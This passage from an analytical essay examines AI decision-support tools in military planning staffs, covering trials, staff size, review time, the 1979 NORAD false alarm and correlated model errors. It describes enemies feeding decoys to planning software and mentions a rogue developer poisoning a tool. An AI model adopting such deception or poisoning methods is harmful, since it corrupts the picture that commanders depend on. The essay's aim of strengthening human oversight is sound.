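Several NATO organisations outside the US have begun similar trials. The Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence's *Multidomain Operations Wargame Supported by Generative AI* describes a September 2025 game in Slovenia that explored how language models could support decisions in mountain warfare. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO’s Premier Deterrence and Defence Exercise STEADFAST DUEL 2025 Begins* (2025) reports that NATO also planned to try a digital command system with language models during a large headquarters exercise. Both announcements describe what the organisers hoped to learn. Rasputitsa, another NATO trial, provides more useful evidence because the Joint Warfare Centre reported failures as well as aims.

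Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, write that Chinese procurement documents describe decision-support systems partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. If that is why China uses AI in its headquarters, the division of labour has a serious problem, because the officers who most need the software's help may also be the least able to challenge it.

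Procurement documents are weak evidence of practice. They record what a buyer wants, and the finished system may work badly or never reach a headquarters. Instructors and students at the US Army's staff college claim that China's armed forces already use AI at scale to plan campaigns, but supporting that claim would require evidence from Chinese exercises or headquarters. American officers also have an incentive to emphasise Chinese progress when they ask for money to adopt AI themselves.

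### Whether AI should shrink the staff

In a War on the Rocks essay mainly about the size of American headquarters, Richards and Arrington propose using AI to shrink the part of a staff that produces information, while keeping the part that coordinates and answers for it largely intact. They want the Pentagon to test the idea in one headquarters first.

Richards and Arrington would start with the running estimate, a staff section's continually updated assessment of the situation. Officers spend much of their time collecting data and assembling briefings, yet Richards and Arrington report that the Army found commanders routinely leave these briefings without the knowledge they need to decide. Adding specialists can make this worse, because each new section has to coordinate with the others. Six sections form 15 possible pairs, and adding one for cyber and one for space raises that to 28.

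A smaller staff would also need less equipment and give off fewer radio signals, which would make it harder for an enemy to find. Richards and Arrington think that giving every section an AI assistant while keeping the same structure would waste the chance to shrink the staff. They would keep experienced officers to question the software's output and leave decisions about risk to the commander.

Their evidence includes the DASH-3 experiment, but they acknowledge that the developers of the best software had prepared the data first. This matters more for their argument than they acknowledge, because preparing data is part of producing information. A headquarters that cut those jobs might lose the people who know which fuel report is out of date, and the software would then have worse data than it had in the experiment.

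A running estimate should show the commander what matters, but the AI tools in the Global 21 game were unreliable at this. The game's technology also needed extra people to run it. The instructors and students at the staff college want dedicated knowledge managers and prompt engineers in headquarters from brigade upwards. New jobs like these may therefore replace some of the jobs that AI removes.

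At the staff college, the agent found a fuel shortage that a whole section had missed, which supports the proposal. But other officers had to catch the same agent's underestimate of enemy missiles. A smaller staff could keep both benefits only if it included someone who knew enough about missiles and was free to check.

Richards and Arrington raise several objections themselves. A headquarters can better survive the loss of a section chief when more than one person knows the job. Officers may trust a polished analysis they did not build, and may lose the ability to plan without machines. *Automating the Action Officer*, an earlier War on the Rocks essay about the Pentagon's bureaucracy, warns that too much automation could weaken critical thinking and break the chain of accountability, and that uneven automation can leave teams that depend on each other working at very different speeds.

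Headquarters would also still need a supply of experienced officers, many of whom learn to challenge estimates by spending years producing them. Suppose a headquarters has 40 junior officers doing this work and needs four of them each year to fill more senior jobs. It can promote the best tenth. If it cuts the 40 posts to ten, it has to promote four in every ten, and those four will have spent less time doing the work by hand. Training could replace some of that experience, but the time it takes would use up part of the saving.

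The pilot that Richards and Arrington propose could settle some of this. Two similar headquarters could plan the same operation, one with its normal staff and the other with a smaller staff and more AI. Referees could plant errors in the data given to both, such as a wrong fuel figure or an outdated map, and count how many each staff found. They could then ask the two commanders to name the assumptions their plans depended on. The comparison should also count everyone who keeps the software running, because replacing ten officers with ten technicians would not make a headquarters smaller.

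## What fails under deception, speed and lost connections

The best tool in DASH-3 worked on data that its developers had cleaned. In a war, the enemy would try to falsify that data, rush the people checking the plans and cut the network that connects them to the software. A headquarters can also cause some of these problems.

### Planning from a false picture

Suppose the enemy has one missile battery near the port. The enemy hides its launchers behind the northern beach and sets up inflatable copies, with heaters and radio transmitters, behind the southern one. The sensors report missiles in the south, so the software recommends landing in the north. It may produce ten thousand variations of that landing, all of which send the ships towards the real battery.

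This can happen because decision-support systems first build a picture of the situation from scattered data, and can then generate and rank courses of action that fit it (*Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Testing each plan against more enemy replies won't help if every test has the battery in the wrong place.

With invented figures, say the picture has a 70 per cent chance of being right. The northern landing has an 80 per cent chance of success if the picture is right and 20 per cent if it is false:

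0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 per cent

A larger search might find a northern landing that succeeds 85 per cent of the time when the picture is right, which raises the total to 65.5 per cent. If a reconnaissance team can instead find out where the real battery is, the staff can keep the original landing when the picture is right and switch to an overland plan with a 60 per cent chance when it is false. The total is then 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60, or 74 per cent. Checking one fact gains 12 points, while the larger search gains 3.5. The larger search could also do harm, because a plan that fits the false picture more closely may fail more badly when that picture is wrong.

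Human staffs fall for deception too. In 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade German commanders that the main invasion would come near Calais instead of Normandy. AI makes some kinds of deception easier. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes how a force could release masses of generated images to overload an opponent's analysts, or to distract them from a genuine photograph that reveals a unit's position.

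Defense One (2025) reports that deception has become more important in Ukraine because sensors cover so much of the battlefield, and that China's work on contesting enemy AI reflects that shift. Chinese companies sell tools that simulate attacks on AI models. They market these tools as defensive, but users can also practice fooling an opponent's software with them.

In their War on the Rocks essay on smaller staffs, Richards and Arrington point out that an enemy can exploit officers' trust in the software by feeding it decoys and false signals, without hacking it. They warn that a headquarters with too few analysts may become "very efficient at processing a corrupted picture". The argument is plausible, but they don't measure how often decoys would change a planning program's recommendation. An exercise could measure this fairly cheaply by giving the same software true data in some runs and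 data with decoys in others.

The best protection against deception is to have the software plan for at least two versions of the situation, including one in which the most convenient piece of intelligence is false. Officers can also keep one source out of the combined intelligence picture and use it as a check. But a staff that doubts everything will act too late, which also helps the enemy. The staff should therefore concentrate on checking the two or three facts that would change its choice of plan.

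### Who gets the time that software saves

Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that advanced AI tools can cut processes from hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes him and describes an earlier demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003.

If that work covered 1,000 targets a day, the 2003 staff would have had two people per target. With Maven, each person would have 50 targets, or 12 minutes per target in a ten-hour shift. This may be enough, since the software now does much of what the 2,000 people did. But neither Cooper's claim nor the staffing comparison measures how carefully anyone checked the results, and both concern targeting, which is more repetitive than planning a campaign.

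Human review starts to fail when the software sets its pace. If a new recommendation arrives every five minutes and a proper review takes 12, an officer receives 96 in an eight-hour shift and can review only 40. The other 56 pile up while aircrews and supply units wait for orders. The officer can ask for help or let the queue grow, but the easiest way to clear it is to spend five minutes on each recommendation, so reviews can get shorter without anyone deciding that they matter less.

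The counterargument is that quicker drafting gives commanders more time to think. Whether it does depends on what happens to the deadline:

| | Time until the decision | Time spent drafting | Time left for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff without software** | 24 hours | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| **Software, same deadline** | 24 hours | 1 hour | 23 hours |
| **Software, earlier deadline** | 4 hours | 1 hour | 3 hours |

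The software saves 15 hours of drafting in both cases. The commander gains time to think only if the deadline moves earlier by less than 15 hours.

Even 23 hours is of little use to a commander who accepts the first plan. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, argues that the willingness to say no has replaced time as the scarcest resource in a headquarters.

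Headquarters could settle much of this from their own records. For each decision, before and after the software came into use, they would need to know when the options arrived, when the commander approved one and what changed in between. They should also record who set the deadline. If the enemy is about to destroy a bridge, a four-hour deadline may be unavoidable. If the deadline got shorter only because the software could meet it, the headquarters gave up time it could have kept. Longer reviews would support the counterargument only if commanders also caught more faults, which the staff could test by planting some.

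A headquarters can protect review time by basing it on how hard a decision is to undo. Staff could approve a new position for a tanker aircraft in a minute, because the aircraft can turn back. An order to cross a neutral border might require at least two hours of review, unless a named senior officer shortens the period and records why. But an enemy who learns about the two-hour minimum can try to act within it.

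### The false alarm of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario appeared on screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) as a mass missile attack on the United States. NORAD is the joint American and Canadian command that watches for such attacks.

The usual explanation, given in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Software was simulating a Soviet attack to test NORAD's computers, and its data somehow got into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

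The same attack appeared on screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, and at the Pentagon's command center. Officers in three places could therefore see the same warning, but it all came from one test. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's command plane for nuclear war, without the president on board.

In a secret report to President Carter, which accompanied Odom's memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained how officers recognized that the alarm was false. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed that NORAD's display conflicted with the warning sensors. The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars had detected no missiles and the warning satellites had detected no launches, though both systems were working. A conference of officers judged the attack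 false less than six minutes after the first alert. According to Brown, no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated.

The officers could make this comparison because the satellites and one type of radar sent data directly to each of the four main command posts, as Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The other three posts also received NORAD's analysis of the submarine threat, so they could check it against data that had not passed through NORAD's computers. If they had received only NORAD's analysis, they might have mistaken three matching screens for confirmation.

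Brown told Carter that the events were reassuring overall, because people had acted with good judgement and the system let them override a computer's mistake. But GAO, Congress's auditing agency, testified in 1985 that false warnings in this period had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that a false alert could have ended much worse during a political crisis or at the same time as a Soviet missile test.

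The next year's false alarms support some of that criticism. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip caused NORAD to send out false counts of attacking missiles. Officers at Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but bomber crews were still ordered to start their engines. The rules then allowed that order on any indication of an attack. An independent source of data prevents less harm if people may act before checking it. Hart and Goldwater report that the duty officer later had instructions, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with the direct data first.

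(The best-known part of the story is a 3 a.m. telephone call telling Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, that 2,200 missiles were coming. The National Security Archive places it in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.)

Keeping tests apart from operations took longer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) reports that in March 1980, during a test at a radar site not yet in service, one simulated target was matched to a real one. NORAD's commander, Lt. Gen. Hartinger, still listed a separate test facility among the major actions to come. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that the facility cost $16 million and let NORAD stop testing software on the live system.

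### Counting sources instead of reports

A planning staff could repeat the 1979 mistake even if its computers work correctly. In Eurasia Review's hypothetical case, several AI-written documents all rest on one event from an exercise. Each document is worded differently, so a reader can't easily tell that they share an origin.

Mistaking copies of one report for independent reports can greatly distort a commander's beliefs. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy has moved its reserves to the port, and a report of the move is four times as likely if they have moved as if they have not. Three independent reports raise the chance to 88 per cent. One report in three versions should raise it only to 31 per cent, but a commander who treats the versions as independent will still put it at 88 per cent.

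The Eurasia Review analysis proposes attaching a record of origin to every fictional event and keeping it through all later summaries, exports and exchanges between allies. AI agents in an exercise should have only limited access to real systems, and only for a set time. Organisers would then test these barriers by deliberately removing an exercise label, replaying an old briefing or sending a simulated order towards a protected system, and recording what got through.

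The most useful version for planning would give each original observation an identifier that every later document based on it has to carry. The software could then show the commander that three reports rest on one observation. Identifiers won't expose an observation that was false from the start. Allies may refuse to reveal where their observations came from, but they could share an identifier without naming the agent or satellite behind it.

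### Planning after the network fails

Richards and Arrington worry that planning skills will fade, which would matter most when the network fails. The loss could go unnoticed until then, because the plans would look good as long as the software worked. Again, this is an argument, not a measured result.

Some evidence comes from a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards.

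The fall is consistent with doctors having come to rely on the software, but the study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain some of it. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from planning a military operation. A doctor practises several times a day, while a military staff may plan only a few large operations a year, so the staff's skills could fade faster or might never have been strong. The low score for human plans in DASH-3 gives some support to the idea that they were never strong, although the conditions there were harsh.

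A headquarters could keep a smaller model on its own computers for when the connection fails. In *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of nine language models on 136 military scenarios, small models designed to run on local devices scored below 0.25 on all but the simplest scenarios. Models that run on a company's servers stayed above 0.65 even on highly complex ones. Newer small models may do better, and a headquarters with enough power and cooling could run a large downloadable model, but that equipment would make the headquarters harder to move and hide.

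The military can also lose access to the software for political reasons. Defense One (2026) reported in March that President Trump had barred the federal government from using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, said he was mainly concerned that military users might depend too much on one untrustworthy tool, which a rogue developer could poison.

The obvious remedy is to practise without the tool fairly often. If a staff holds six planning exercises a year and does one in ten by hand, an officer on a two-year posting will take part in an average of only 1.2 manual exercises. It would be better to switch off the software without warning halfway through some of the other exercises. The staff would then have to continue from a plan it did not fully write, which is harder than starting again and closer to what would happen in war. A printed list of the plan's assumptions,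 restraints and decision points would help. Organisers could record how long the staff took to produce a workable order, and repeat the test each year to see whether its skills were fading.

### When every staff uses the same model

Armies have several headquarters partly so that one can catch another's mistakes. This works well only if their errors are independent. Officers who attended the same staff college already share blind spots, and using the same AI model across headquarters could make this worse.

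Buying different models may protect a headquarters from shared mistakes less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company tended to share more of their mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. The errors of the two best models may therefore be less independent than those of two mediocre ones.

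Some of this agreement could arise because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would otherwise expect. Two models that both fail on hard questions will agree more often than their average accuracy predicts, even if neither influenced the other.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Spiro concludes that the models behave almost like a single forecaster, but this depends heavily on the baseline. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0, so both models' errors on a question contain the same outcome. If yes and no were equally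 common, the errors of two people who independently picked random forecasts between 0 and 1 would have a correlation of about 0.75.

All three models overestimated the chance that the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a more convincing sign of shared bias. If a staff asked them whether the neighbour would enter the war, three high estimates would be weaker confirmation than they seemed. Spiro found no clear evidence that human forecasters had adopted the models' errors, but the study was too small to rule out that they had.

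Shared models could also make plans easier to predict, a weakness that Gallitelli lists among the unsolved problems of AI in military planning. An enemy with access to the same model could describe the port as the task force probably sees it, ask for a plan a hundred times and defend the route that comes up most often.

*AdvPlan-Bench* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much harm this might do. Like COA-Bench, it tests a fixed Blue plan against Red's replies. Over 150 synthetic scenarios, Blue won 82 per cent of the time when Red picked the highest-quality of eight replies, but only 70 per cent when an offline stand-in for a language model supplied the reply. However, the stand-in was slightly less effective than the best of eight on the benchmark's other main measure, Blue's average advantage. The benchmark also does not test whether Red could have guessed Blue's plan.

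An enemy could learn where to lay mines without guessing the exact plan. If 60 of its hundred attempts use the main road, it can mine that road, even if no two of the plans have the same timetable. There is good reason to doubt that it could guess the plan exactly. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) calls the outputs of language models inherently unpredictable, and in the nuclear benchmark the same model often gave different answers to the same question.

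Staffs can ask models for more varied plans. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the prompt reliably increased the diversity of models' answers on open-ended tasks, though it does not settle how alike different models are. Staffs should measure variety in routes, timing and forces, because differently worded plans that all take the same road would not help a planner.

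A headquarters can also choose its models for their differences. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases. Before buying a second model, the headquarters could run both on old exercises and check how often they missed the same things. Finally, when several plans are almost equally good and officers have judged all of them acceptable, the commander can choose between them by lot. An enemy with the same software might then work out the shortlist, but not which plan the draw would pick.
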